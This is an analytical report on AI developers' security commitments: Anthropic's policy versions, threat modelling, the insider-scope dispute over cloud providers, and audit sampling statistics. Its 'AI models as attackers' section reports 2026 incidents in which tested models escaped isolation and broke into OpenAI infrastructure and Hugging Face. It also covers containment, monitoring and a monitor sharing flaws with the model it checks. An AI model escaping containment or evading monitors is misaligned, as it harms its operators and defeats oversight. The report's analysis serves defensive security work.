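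Version 3.4 includes a narrow commitment for when Anthropic is in the lead. If Anthropic has or is about to have a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. A lead in weapons-related capabilities alone does not trigger this commitment. Clear evidence about competitors' unreleased models will also be hard to get.

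Anthropic also promises that if all the relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments, it will match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk. If a single competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, though it will not necessarily delay a model to do so. Both promises depend on knowing how well other companies protect their models. Companies have good reasons to hide the details of their security, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information it needs. Published evidence from independent audits would make such promises easier to apply, because a company could show that its protections work without describing them to attackers.

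### What happened to the audit clause

Version 3.4 of the policy omits the audit clause. It does not require independent validation of the security threat model, sampling-based audits of controls or break-in tests by recognised experts. It mentions red-teaming only as a way to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give answers its developer has tried to block.

Version 3.4 gives only a weak basis for arguing that the clause survives indirectly. In it, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve "our ASL-3 protections" and links those words to its May 2025 announcement. The announcement describes the controls without mentioning audits, but it links to the full report, which quotes the old standard as an appendix. A promise to keep a set of protections does not clearly include a promise to keep having them audited, and Anthropic's summary of the protections in version 3.4 mentions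 "a number of noteworthy security controls" but no audit of them.

None of this shows that Anthropic has stopped auditing its security. It needs regular audits to keep its ISO certificates, and in 2025 it said it would keep hiring penetration testers and red-teamers. But it could stop the checks described in the old clause and still comply with the new policy.

### External review under the new policy

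Instead of Safeguards Reports, Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. Each must describe the security measures for the models it covers, discuss their effectiveness, and disclose noteworthy changes since the previous report. Anthropic can leave details that would help attackers out of the public version, but must disclose that it has removed something. At least 200 employees see the complete text. This helps guard against false claims because some of those employees will know how the controls work in practice. However, a version of this commitment from earlier in 2026 gave the complete text to all staff with regular clearance.

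Anthropic says it is working towards regular outside review of these reports. For now, it must arrange a review in two situations. The first is when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits so much that readers could not form their own view of the risk. The second is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review, which the Trust has had the power to do since April 2026.

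The first situation may be slow to arise because of how Anthropic defines the threshold, which has two alternative tests. A model meets the first by replacing all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost. The second is met if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each increase threefold in a normal year, for a combined factor of nine. At double the speed, the factor would be 81, or two years of progress in one. If progress from other sources slowed by half and AI tools made up the difference, the overall speed would stay the same. Under a July 2026 clarification, the second test would not be met in that case, even though AI was contributing a great deal.

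To keep reviews independent, the reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or depend entirely on companies like it for revenue. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers see almost everything, have about 30 days to respond, and can publish criticism as long as they do not reveal confidential information.

The rules are less suited to checking security. They call for expertise in testing models for dangerous capabilities and tendencies, but do not mention experience in security audits. Anthropic may divide a report among several reviewers by subject, so it could give the security chapters to a specialist. Even a specialist would be reviewing a document. If a report stated that two people approve every request to read the weights, the reviewer could ask follow-up questions, but the policy does not give them a right to pick a sample of requests from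 the logs and check that each had two approvals.

About once a year, an outside firm must also check whether Anthropic followed the main procedures in its policy. Under the policy, this review covers procedure and not "substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that every Risk Report came out on time without checking whether anyone could steal the model weights.

Anthropic (2026) says in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it recently committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, with deeper access to models and internal information than outside evaluators usually get. By 15 December 2026, it intends to publish a proposal on how governments can support such arrangements, including who pays the evaluators and how to protect their independence. The roadmap does not specify whether the evaluators' access will include security logs. If it does, they could do some of the work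 that the old audit clause described.

### Security goals in the roadmap

The roadmap contains Anthropic's more concrete plans for security. The company calls them public goals rather than hard commitments, and promises to grade its own progress openly. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic now has almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, because it promises to make a good argument but decides for itself what counts as one.

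Anthropic's main security goal, due on 1 July 2027, is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements across the company. The public version omits the list, so outsiders will have to rely on Anthropic's own account of whether it has succeeded. In October 2026 the company added goals for the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platforms, because it is building more data centres of its own. A second goal, due on 1 January 2027, is to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI systems search them for signs of theft, sabotage or worrying behaviour by insiders.

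Anthropic also planned ambitious research projects, which it calls moonshots. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of earlier versions of the roadmap, lists seven candidates from February 2026. By April the company had begun only one of these, a small-scale simulation of how its work would function under extreme security, including isolated networks and matching physical protection. It had also begun a project that was not on the list, a way to verify that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, which would reveal whether an attacker had secretly altered the model.

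Anthropic has publicly reported both progress and shortfalls on the first project. In May 2026 it moved the initial phase's deadline from 15 May to 30 September to concentrate on its general list of improvements. It also reported scepticism that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive. In October, Anthropic announced that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the project. It had built prototype environments to measure lost productivity, listed the controls it would need, and begun to introduce them. In the same update, it disclosed that it had not focused on the physical protection in the original plan.

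"Broadly achieved" is a generous grade for a project that skipped part of its plan, but readers can dispute it only because Anthropic published both the original goal and the omission. They are less able to check a grade for the main security goal because the public has never seen what is on the list.

The second project produced a working prototype that checks outputs from Anthropic's live systems. While building it, the company began signing all internal traffic of model outputs, which exposed one rare, harmless error. This work addresses tampering more than theft, since copying the weights would not change the outputs.

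In October 2026 Anthropic also said it had completed a goal called "world-class internal red-teaming". The project built an automated system for finding jailbreaks in the filters against biological weapons, and the system equalled or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons. Nobody tried to break into the company, so the result does not show how well the model weights are protected from theft.

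### Promises about algorithmic secrets

The ASL-3 Security Standard covers only weights. In 2025, Anthropic stated that its wider security programme also protects other intellectual property, but gave no details. The non-binding plan of October 2024 was more specific. It included role-based permissions for access to training techniques and hyperparameters (the settings a developer chooses for a training run) and monitoring of access to other valuable intellectual property.

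In February 2026, one of Anthropic's seven candidate projects was to identify its most valuable algorithmic secrets and find a way to give them extra protection, but the company did not choose it. The proposal suggests that Anthropic did not yet have a list of these secrets it was satisfied with. Without one, it could not meaningfully claim to meet any of RAND's insight security levels.

Version 3.4 sets no security requirement for algorithmic secrets, a significant omission in a policy that treats the automation of AI research as one of its most serious thresholds. If AI systems discover training methods much faster than people do, those methods could soon be worth more to a rival than the weights of any one model.

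### Where the public evidence places Anthropic

Anthropic grades its security against its own standard rather than RAND's levels. The published documents allow a rough placement on RAND's scale, but that placement is inferred from the company's own descriptions rather than tested.

The controls reported in 2025 go beyond SL2. Approval by a second person and software that blocks unapproved programs both fit SL3, which should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. But the ASL-3 standard does not cover insiders who have or can request access to systems that process the weights, so meeting that standard does not show that a developer has reached SL3.

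Another gap concerns how researchers use the models. At SL3, staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard. In February 2026, Anthropic listed among its candidate projects a pilot in which all work with its models, including research and training, would go through such software "rather than interaction with raw model weights". Proposing a pilot suggests that Anthropic did not yet work this way everywhere, so some staff or systems probably still handled raw weights at that time, although other controls may have made copying difficult.

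There is less evidence that Anthropic meets the higher levels. SL4 requires the most important protections to be in hardware, including a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Anthropic has not disclosed whether its bandwidth limits are enforced in hardware, and described them as preliminary in 2025. SL5 requires weights not in production use to stay on an isolated network. In October 2026, Anthropic was still testing prototypes of isolated environments and planned to run models in them "in the near future".

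From this evidence, a cautious reader would conclude that Anthropic exceeds SL2 and meets much of SL3, but would want an independent assessment before accepting a claim to SL4. This estimate could be too low, because the company deliberately withholds details of its defences, or too high, because it assumes that every control is in place as reported, and Anthropic has acknowledged an undisclosed number of exceptions to some of them.

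## Threat models and their independent validation

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is meant to stop criminal gangs but not a state that specifically targets the company. Developers make choices like this in their threat models, which determine the rest of their security work because engineers build controls for the attacks listed there and auditors test those controls.

### From assets to remaining risk

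A threat model starts with the assets and their locations. For model weights, the company needs to find every copy, including those on training clusters, in backups and on the servers of cloud companies that run the model for customers.

The company then decides which attackers to plan for. Anthropic's policy covers hacktivists (people who hack for political causes), criminal and terrorist groups, corporate espionage teams, some employees, and state-sponsored hackers who use untargeted techniques. The scope is ambiguous because two Anthropic documents define the exclusions differently. The policy excludes about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, while Anthropic's 2025 report on implementing the standard excludes all actors at the level of an "advanced persistent threat", a loose term for skilled groups that stay hidden in a network for a long time. A highly skilled criminal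 gang that ranked just below those ten or so groups would be in scope under the policy but could be out of scope under the report.

Next come the attack vectors. Anthropic considered six, which together follow an attack from start to finish:

| Vector | Examples | Phase of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Employee devices | Malware, phishing, stolen laptops | Getting in |
| Supply chain | Tampered software libraries, attacks on cloud providers | Getting in |
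| Physical attacks | Office break-ins, surveillance devices, coercion of employees | Getting in |
| Cloud infrastructure and services | Attacks on internet-facing servers, badly configured cloud storage | Getting in |
| Privilege escalation | Turning limited access into access to the weights | Moving deeper |
| Exfiltration | Sending data out through the network or a third-party service | Taking the weights |

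The company also rates how likely each attack is and how much harm it would do. Many organisations score both from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores, which works badly for rare catastrophes. A theft of model weights with a likelihood of 1 and an impact of 5 gets the same score as frequent laptop losses with a likelihood of 5 and an impact of 1.

Impact ratings also depend on how the company defines the worst outcome. OpenAI has two safety policies and acknowledges that the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently from the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models subject to the EU's AI Act. OpenAI could therefore give the same theft two different ratings.

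Finally, the company matches controls to the attacks and estimates the risk that remains. OpenAI does this for misuse of its models, using threat models that already account for its safeguards. Someone with enough authority then has to accept the remaining risk, pay to reduce it, or stop the activity that creates it.

### From a phishing email to the weights

Rating each attack separately can hide how attacks combine. MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue that Anthropic's policy suggests using, helps with this. It groups attackers' techniques by their immediate goal, such as stealing logins. MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, compiles the catalogue largely from reports of real intrusions.

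Suppose a criminal gang emails a research engineer a link that installs malware. The table lists controls that Anthropic reported in 2025, but the probabilities are invented. Each is the chance that the gang completes a step after completing all the earlier ones.

| Goal | What the gang does | Control | Chance without the control | Chance with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Installs malware on the engineer's laptop | Only approved programs can run | 50% | 20% |
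| Credential access | Copies the engineer's active login session | Sessions expire, and unusual logins face extra checks | 40% | 20% |
| Privilege escalation | Requests access to the weights in the engineer's name | Physical security key and a second person's approval | 50% | 10% |
| Exfiltration | Sends the file out in small pieces | Limit on outgoing traffic, with alerts | 80% | 25% |

Without the controls, the gang succeeds in 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 8% of attempts. With them, it succeeds in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.1%. No single control is especially strong, but together the four make the attack 80 times less likely to succeed.

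Suppose the engineer's session also gives access to an automated account that can read the weights without anyone's approval. The chance of completing the third step rises from 10% to 100%, and the gang's overall chance rises tenfold, to 1%. A threat model that lists the approval rule but not this exception would understate the risk by a factor of ten.

Tracing the path also shows what each control has to do. Sending data out in small pieces, a technique listed in ATT&CK, can get past an alarm that goes off only for large transfers. A cap on total traffic still works, because the gang has to send the whole file no matter how many pieces it is in.

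ATT&CK gives no probabilities, can't include techniques that nobody has noticed, and covers computer intrusions much better than bribery or recruitment. Anthropic mentions ATT&CK only as an example of best practice, so the company could meet its threat-modelling criterion with a different method.

### What a validator would check

In the audit clause of its policy, Anthropic expects "independent validation of threat modeling and risk assessment results" but does not define it. A reasonable definition is that qualified people who did not build the threat model, and do not gain from a favourable answer, judge whether it is sound enough for the decisions that depend on it. The validator would need to check at least four aspects of the threat model.

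The validator should check that the threat model is complete by drawing up their own list of attacks before reading the company's and then comparing the two. RAND's 38 attack vectors would be a good starting point. In Anthropic's public summary, the examples of physical attacks include breaking into offices but not data centres, and coercing employees but not bribing them. The full internal version probably covers more, since the summary gives only examples, but a validator should confirm that it does.

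Before concluding that a model was not dangerous enough to need ASL-3 protections, Anthropic had to make a compelling case that it had not overlooked any threat model with "a substantial amount of risk". The test was looser for theft of the weights, where Anthropic only had to "sufficiently capture the resulting risks". A validator could apply the stricter test to both.

The validator should also check why the threat model excludes certain attacks. A company may leave out an attack because it is very unlikely, because another control already deals with it, or because defending against it would cost too much. The first two reasons are factual claims that need evidence. The third is a decision to accept a risk, and the threat model should identify who made it.

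Ratings also need evidence. If a company puts the chance of getting malware past its laptop controls at 20%, the validator should ask how it arrived at that number. A record of past attempts is better evidence than a vote in a meeting. Anthropic used red-team exercises to find oversights in its controls. Results like these could support the ratings, although a few exercises are not enough to estimate a small probability precisely.

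Finally, the validator should check what would make the company revise the threat model. The policy required Anthropic to plan for revisions and to re-approve its safeguards at least once a year. In 2025 Anthropic promised "regular updates" and risk assessments as often as changing threats required. Specific triggers would be easier to check. For example, the company could commit to a review within 30 days of storing weights with a new cloud provider, discovering an intrusion, or giving a new group of staff access to the weights.

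### Consultation and validation

Anthropic describes a process weaker than independent validation. It wrote that its staff developed the threat models and then used "external partner consultation to validate comprehensive coverage". Although Anthropic uses the word "validate", a company can ignore the advice of outsiders it consults. If a consultant recommended adding data-centre technicians to the list of attackers and the company declined, the consultation would still be complete. A validator would have to conclude either that the company had a good reason to decline or that the threat model had a gap.

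Anthropic named the consultancy Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and a meeting organised by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as sources of expert advice on how people might misuse Claude to build weapons. It was less open about theft of the weights, where it did not name its partners or report their conclusions. But it promised to keep hiring third parties to review its risk assessments, which could amount to validation if the reviewers are independent and can reach a negative conclusion.

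Experts who see only a summary of the threat model can confirm that its categories are sensible, but they will not discover a forgotten copy of the weights. Validators need the inventory of copies, network diagrams, incident records, the list of exceptions to controls, and the security terms of contracts with cloud companies. They also need to interview engineers without a manager present, because engineers often know about undocumented shortcuts.

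All this would make the validator a target, because their notes would be very useful to a thief. The validator could reduce this risk by working on the company's premises, as Toner suggested for auditors.

Finding an independent validator is harder than giving one access. A firm that designed the controls has an interest in concluding that the threat model is complete, and a cloud provider has an interest in concluding that cloud providers are not a threat. Either could be described as an "external partner". Few firms understand frontier AI infrastructure, and many of those want AI developers as long-term customers, so a perfectly independent validator may not exist. The developer can at least disclose who validated the threat model, who paid for the work and what else the validator sells to the developer.

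### Which employees count as attackers

Anthropic's policy definition of an insider is a good test of what validation should cover, because a small change in wording moved many people out of scope. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), in force from 31 March, promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee working for a foreign intelligence service.

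Version 2.2 replaced it on 14 May. In the new text, Anthropic promised controls against "basic" insider risk and excluded insiders who were either "sophisticated" or state-compromised. It also defined sophistication by access instead of skill. A sophisticated insider is someone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them. The change affects some kinds of employee and not others:

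| Employee | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| A receptionist with no access to these systems, acting alone | In scope | In scope |
| An angry engineer who can request access, acting alone | In scope | Out of scope |
| A receptionist whom a foreign state has blackmailed | Unclear | Out of scope |
| An engineer whom a foreign intelligence service has trained | Out of scope | Out of scope |

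The blackmailed receptionist is hard to classify under version 2.1. The footnote on insiders did not exclude them, because they are not "highly sophisticated", but the main text of both versions excludes state programmes that target Anthropic by compromising insiders.

The new definitions also overlap. Version 2.2 defines a basic insider as someone without persistent or temporary access. An engineer who could request access but has not done so fits that definition, but also fits the definition of a sophisticated insider because they can request it. Two careful auditors could therefore classify the same engineer differently.

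Taken literally, the standard's definition excludes anyone who can request access to the weights, and that includes everyone who can use Anthropic's two-person approval procedure. The procedure therefore restrains people the standard does not cover. It is still relevant to the standard, because a criminal who takes over an engineer's account is in scope and would also need a second person's approval. But the standard does not require Anthropic to show that the procedure would stop the engineer.

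Excluding these employees is defensible in principle, because people who need access to do their jobs are very hard to defend against, and a company already has strong reasons to vet them and keep their number small. However, the policy's only stated reason for its exclusions does not apply to them. Anthropic expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase the excluded groups' ability to do harm. That makes sense for a state with its own weapons scientists, but an angry engineer might publish the weights or sell them to someone the model would help a great deal. A validator should have asked for a separate justification for excluding employees.

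### The dispute over cloud providers

The word "insider" caused a second dispute in November 2025, this time in public. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that Anthropic had probably failed its own standard because other companies' data centres hold Claude's weights. The argument in this forum post has four premises:

1. The standard covers corporate espionage teams, with no exemption for those of Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
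2. Copies of Claude's weights are in many of these companies' ordinary data centres.
3. A senior executive at one of them could give its espionage team almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty.

If all four are true, Anthropic is not highly protected against a group that its standard includes.

The premise about location has the best public support. Customers can use Claude through these companies' cloud services in many regions, which suggests that the weights are in data centres there. The claim that these are ordinary data centres without special precautions is an inference.

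The premise about physical access is also an inference. Habryka suggested that a provider could alter its access logs or quietly route a new copy of the model to a different machine. Even if Anthropic could inspect the logs, it would have trouble confirming that they were accurate.

Habryka supported the claim that a team could extract the weights by arguing that a computer's memory is hard to protect from someone who controls the machine. Anthropic has published a paper on what better protection would require, and Habryka observed that most of the paper's recommendations were not yet standard practice in data centres. That is reasonable evidence about the industry, but it does not establish what Anthropic's partners do.

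The argument also works only if the standard requires protection against every group in scope. But the standard requires Anthropic to be highly protected against "most attackers' attempts", so Anthropic might meet it despite a weakness that only three companies in the world could exploit.

Habryka did not think Anthropic's choice was especially reckless. He estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable espionage team, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider such a theft worth the risk within a year. His main concern was whether the policy constrained Anthropic at all.

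### How Anthropic staff replied

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends its ASL-3 protections to all cloud environments and had made no exceptions for the providers in the post. He declined to discuss specific partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant a provider's executives could not extract the weights. He later reported that Clinton had replied briefly, saying the May update, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

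Another Anthropic employee, identified in the thread as Holden, argued that the attack was out of scope. He understood "insider" to include people at partner companies, citing a CISA web page on insider threats. He also doubted that cloud companies have teams whose job is to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft while AI capabilities remain near today's level. At that level of capability, he was mainly worried about individual terrorists and small groups.

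Habryka objected that most readers would take "insider" to mean Anthropic's own employees, or at most its contractors. He estimated that under that reading, the standard would not cover threats from 50 to 100 people, while under the broader reading it would not cover threats from 2,000 to 3,000. He also thought the broader reading led to absurd results, because if executives at partner companies count as sophisticated insiders, Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to a rival's chief executive and still comply with its policy.

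Holden replied that he had associated sophisticated insiders with authorised access to the weights, and he did not think thousands of people at partner companies had such access. But the policy refers to people with access to "systems that process model weights", a much larger group that could include anyone who can log in to the right server. Holden wrote that he had asked colleagues but still did not know why the policy used this wording.

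His clarification partly revived the original argument. If only authorised people count as sophisticated insiders, then Anthropic again has to be able to stop a data-centre manager without authorisation from stealing the weights. Holden guessed that such people would find this quite difficult but was not confident. He later said his impression was that Anthropic did meet the standard against them, though he did not know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls.

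The two employees' replies are compatible, because Anthropic could apply the same controls in every data centre without claiming that they would stop a provider's own leadership. But outsiders could not tell from the exchange which people Anthropic claimed the controls would stop, and apparently some people at Anthropic could not tell either.

Anthropic's criterion on third-party environments extends the threat-modelling requirement to partners' systems, so the threat model should also cover partners' buildings and staff. Anthropic's six vectors include attacks on cloud providers, but the public summary does not mention attacks by the providers themselves.

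The insider protections and audit logs that Anthropic requires of partners help against a dishonest technician. They help much less if a partner's leadership orders the attack, because the partner runs the controls and writes the logs. A validator would want evidence that the partner could not fake, such as chips that encrypt the weights in memory and prove to Anthropic which software is running. The validator could also ask how many people at each partner have authorised access, and how many have physical or administrative access to the machines. Anthropic could share those numbers in confidence, so its reluctance to discuss partnerships in public would not be an obstacle.

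### Whether a validator may challenge the scope

Both disputes are about which attackers should be in scope, not how well Anthropic analysed those it chose. A validator who accepted the scope in version 2.2 could have rated the threat model excellent without considering attacks by an angry engineer or a cloud executive.

The wording of the audit clause fits this narrow role, since it calls for validation of the "results" of threat modelling, while the policy sets the scope. A good argument for leaving the scope alone is that every standard excludes some attackers, and how much risk to accept is partly a value judgement that a hired expert has no special authority to make. If validators could add attackers without limit, no company would pass. Requirements could also vary between validators, as one might insist on protection against every state and another only against criminals.

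But a company with sole control of the scope can turn any failure into a pass by redefining the scope. Sensible validation would leave the final decision about acceptable risk to the company, or to a regulator where the law gives it that power, but would let the validator challenge the basis for that decision. The validator could demand the evidence for factual claims, such as the tests cited to show that excluded groups gain little from the model. The validator could also reject a definition that puts the same person both in and out of scope.

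The validator should state in its conclusion what the threat model excludes and how large the exclusions are. For version 2.2, it should say that the threat model covers outsiders without state backing but leaves out employees and partner staff who can reach systems that process the weights, and it should give their number. Calling this threat model complete would be misleading. With the number, a board member can ask whether excluding that many people, whether 80 or 3,000, is acceptable.

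Holden promised to push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. He also concluded that making the policy so detailed had probably been a mistake. Detailed definitions can become outdated as a company learns more about the threats. But Habryka could identify the problem only because the policy was specific enough to check.

### AI models as attackers

Every attacker on Anthropic's 2025 list is a person or a group of people. Version 2.2 of the policy mentions an AI system that tries to subvert its operators' goals, but only as an example of a future risk. Several incidents in 2026 made that risk much less hypothetical.

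During internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls isolating them and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, and the models were running with reduced safeguards so the tests could measure their full abilities. Kovacs, an editor at the trade publication SecurityWeek, reported that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar incidents, all connected with tests by the security firm Irregular.

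TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* explains that some models got out of their test environments by exploiting software flaws, while others got out because someone had misconfigured the environment and left a route to the internet open. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, the agents had live internet access so that they could download tools. According to OpenAI, they were allowed to attack only the simulated networks, so part of the boundary depended solely on the agents following an instruction.

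Unlike a criminal gang, a model starts inside the company. In the phishing example, a model running on a research cluster might already have the foothold that the gang needs two steps to gain. Only the approval rule and the traffic limit would then remain, and on the same invented figures the chance of success would rise from 0.1% to 0.1 × 0.25 = 2.5%. A developer may also run thousands of copies of a model at once, which gives a rare failure many chances to occur.

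Anthropic's categories do not clearly cover a model that is itself the attacker. The policy uses "insider" in connection with employees, so the more natural reading is that a model is not on the list at all. Read literally, though, version 2.2 might class a model as a sophisticated insider and exclude it, because a model has access to the systems that process model weights by running on them.

OpenAI has begun to restrict its models much as a company restricts staff it does not fully trust. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes security measures as limits on what AI systems can access or affect. After the Hugging Face incident, the company paused frontier models on its research clusters if they could run code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each use before allowing it to resume. It now requires stronger isolation for code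 that models write and has removed some permanent access rights. It also redesigned its networks so that breaking into one system does not by itself open a route to the internet.

OpenAI also expanded its automated monitoring of model activity, including for signs of data theft. If a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical boundary and staff cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the activity. The company estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* used containment in isolated environments as its main heading for safety during research.

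These measures also help against human thieves, since a hacker who takes over a research machine faces the same isolation and monitoring. But OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. A validator would need to check whether the defending model and the suspected attacker are versions of the same system. If they are, a flaw that leads one to break the rules might lead the other to overlook the violation, so the threat model should not count them as independent.

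## Sampling-based audits of security controls

A sound threat model helps a company choose the right controls, but engineers may still skip them. To find out whether they do, an auditor tests operating effectiveness by checking records of what people did. A large company produces too many records to read, so the auditor usually examines a sample and draws a conclusion about the rest. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard expected "a sampling-based audit of the operating effectiveness of the defined controls".

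The method comes from accounting. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its *AS 2315* defines audit sampling as applying a procedure to less than 100% of a group of items to evaluate some characteristic of the group. The standard applies to financial audits, so it is not binding on audits of an AI developer's security, but the same steps and mathematics apply.

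### Testing a two-person approval rule

Suppose a developer's staff received permission to read model weights 12,000 times last year. As at Anthropic, a second person has to approve each request when someone makes it, and the permission expires automatically.

The auditor first defines a deviation, meaning an event in which someone did not follow the control. A grant with no approver is an obvious deviation, but other cases need a decision in advance:

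| What the record shows | Is it a deviation? |
|---|---|
| The requester approved the request from a second account. | Yes, because one person did both jobs. |
| The approval came five minutes after the access began. | Yes, if the rule requires approval beforehand. |
| The approver had no authority to approve such requests. | Yes. |
| The requester's own subordinate approved. | No, if the rule allows it. The fault is in the design. |
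| The justification consists of the word "work". | Only if the rule sets a minimum for justifications. |

If the auditor leaves these questions until the results are in, the company has every reason to argue that each awkward case complies.

Next, the auditor obtains the population, the full list of events in the period, and draws a sample from it. Every event should have a chance of selection, including those in August and on public holidays. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed six large accounting firms and found that five allowed "haphazard" selection, in which the auditor picks items without using random numbers. Auditors have little excuse for this with an access log, since a computer can quickly pick 60 of 12,000 entries at random.

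For each selected grant, the auditor inspects the request, the approver's identity and authority on that date, and the times of approval, access and expiry. AUASB's *ASAE 3402 Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organisation* (2022), the Australian version of an international standard for auditing service providers, requires the auditor to use other procedures besides asking staff whether they follow the rule. If the record of an approval is missing and the auditor cannot test the grant in another way, the grant counts as a deviation, because otherwise a company could improve its results by losing records.

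Finally, the auditor investigates the cause of each deviation. An engineer who borrowed a colleague's login to avoid asking for access is more worrying than an approver who forgot to click a button. The auditor can then test more grants, look for another control that makes up for the failure, or conclude that the control is ineffective. In the survey by Christensen and colleagues, two firms allowed auditors to double the sample and accept the control if they found no further deviations. Another firm typically did not allow this, because it expected a larger sample to reveal more deviations.

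### What a clean sample shows

Suppose the auditor tests 60 grants and finds no deviations. Staff may have followed the rule every time, or the auditor may have been lucky. If a fraction p of all grants lacked approval, the chance that n randomly chosen grants are all in order is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

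- For n = 25, the bound is 11.3%.
- For n = 60, it is 4.9%.
- For n = 500, it is 0.6%.

If the true rate were above the bound, fewer than 1 in 20 samples would be clean. Auditors can also look these figures up in tables such as McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which comes from an AICPA guide.

A clean sample of 60 is therefore compatible with nearly 600 unapproved grants out of 12,000, and a clean sample of 25 with about 1,350. The true number may well be zero, but the sample alone cannot establish that. Population size hardly affects the percentage. With 120,000 grants, a clean sample of 60 would still give an upper bound of 4.9%, or nearly 6,000 unapproved grants.

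One deviation in a sample of 60 raises the upper bound on the deviation rate to 7.7%, and two raise it to 10.2%. Whether this is acceptable depends on the tolerable rate, the highest deviation rate at which the auditor would still rely on the control as planned. The PCAOB suggests a tolerable rate of 5% or less if the auditor wants high assurance from the sample alone, and 10% or more if other evidence supports the conclusion. In its example, 60 items without a deviation are enough for a tolerable rate of 5%, but two or more deviations may be too many.

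Samples this small are normal. The firms that gave figures to Christensen and colleagues used tolerable rates of 5 to 10% and mostly wanted 90 to 95% confidence, which requires samples of 22 to 59 items. Wolters Kluwer's *Sampling theory* describes a traditional rule of thumb under which auditors test 30 instances of any control that operates at least daily. If they find no deviations in those 30, the true deviation rate could still be 9.5%, or over 1,100 unapproved grants in the example. Wolters Kluwer criticises the rule because large organisations that seem to have strong controls have often made exceptions in individual cases.

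### Twelve lapses in a year

If 12 of the 12,000 grants lacked approval, the deviation rate would be 0.1%. A sample of 60 has a 0.5% chance (60 ÷ 12,000) of including any particular grant. The chance that it misses all 12 lapses is about 0.995¹², or 94%, so the auditor would find at least one only about 6% of the time.

The table gives the chance of finding at least one lapse for samples of three sizes.

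| Unapproved grants out of 12,000 | Sample of 25 | Sample of 60 | Sample of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 (10%) | 93% | 99.8% | Nearly 100% |
| 600 (5%) | 72% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| 120 (1%) | 22% | 45% | 99% |
| 12 (0.1%) | 2.5% | 6% | 40% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 4% |

A sample of 60 is very good for detecting that staff have largely stopped following a rule. It is close to useless for finding a rare lapse, though a single lapse may be enough for a thief. The auditor would need to test about 2,650 grants to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the 12 lapses, and 11,400 if there were only one.

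The auditor can also learn about lapses from management. AUASB tells auditors to ask management for a written statement that it has disclosed every instance it knows of in which a control did not operate as described. If the security team already knows about the 12 lapses, the auditor should hear about them this way, but not about lapses that nobody at the company has noticed.

Tolerable deviation rates also make more sense for financial accounts than for model weights. The PCAOB points out that a payment with no recorded approval may still be proper, so errors in the accounts are usually rarer than deviations from the controls. A financial auditor can also assess whether the errors add up to a material amount. If one improper access grant led to the theft of the weights, the loss would be serious even if the other 11,999 grants were in order.

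### Sampling as one layer of evidence

Approval is only one of several barriers, so a lapse does not usually lead to a theft. In the earlier phishing example, a gang that controlled an engineer's session had a 10% chance of accessing the weights when the approval rule applied and a 50% chance when it did not. If staff skip the rule at random for one request in 1,000, the gang's chance rises only to 0.999 × 10% + 0.001 × 50%, or 10.04%. An auditor who accepts that level of risk has not made a serious mistake, and sampling will reveal whether staff skip the rule every day, which is much more dangerous.

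This is a good defence of sampling if the lapses are random. But if staff skip approval whenever someone reports an outage, a gang that learns this can report one itself and raise its chance of getting access to 50%. The deviation rate for the year might be 0.1% in either case, so auditors cannot tell from the rate alone whether the lapses are harmless, scattered mistakes or a way around the control.

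Lapses in different controls can also coincide. An outage that leads staff to skip approval may also shut down the monitoring system. The auditor should therefore investigate the cause of even a single deviation. A 0.1% deviation rate with 12 unrelated causes is much less worrying than the same rate with one cause that an attacker could trigger.

### Checking every grant

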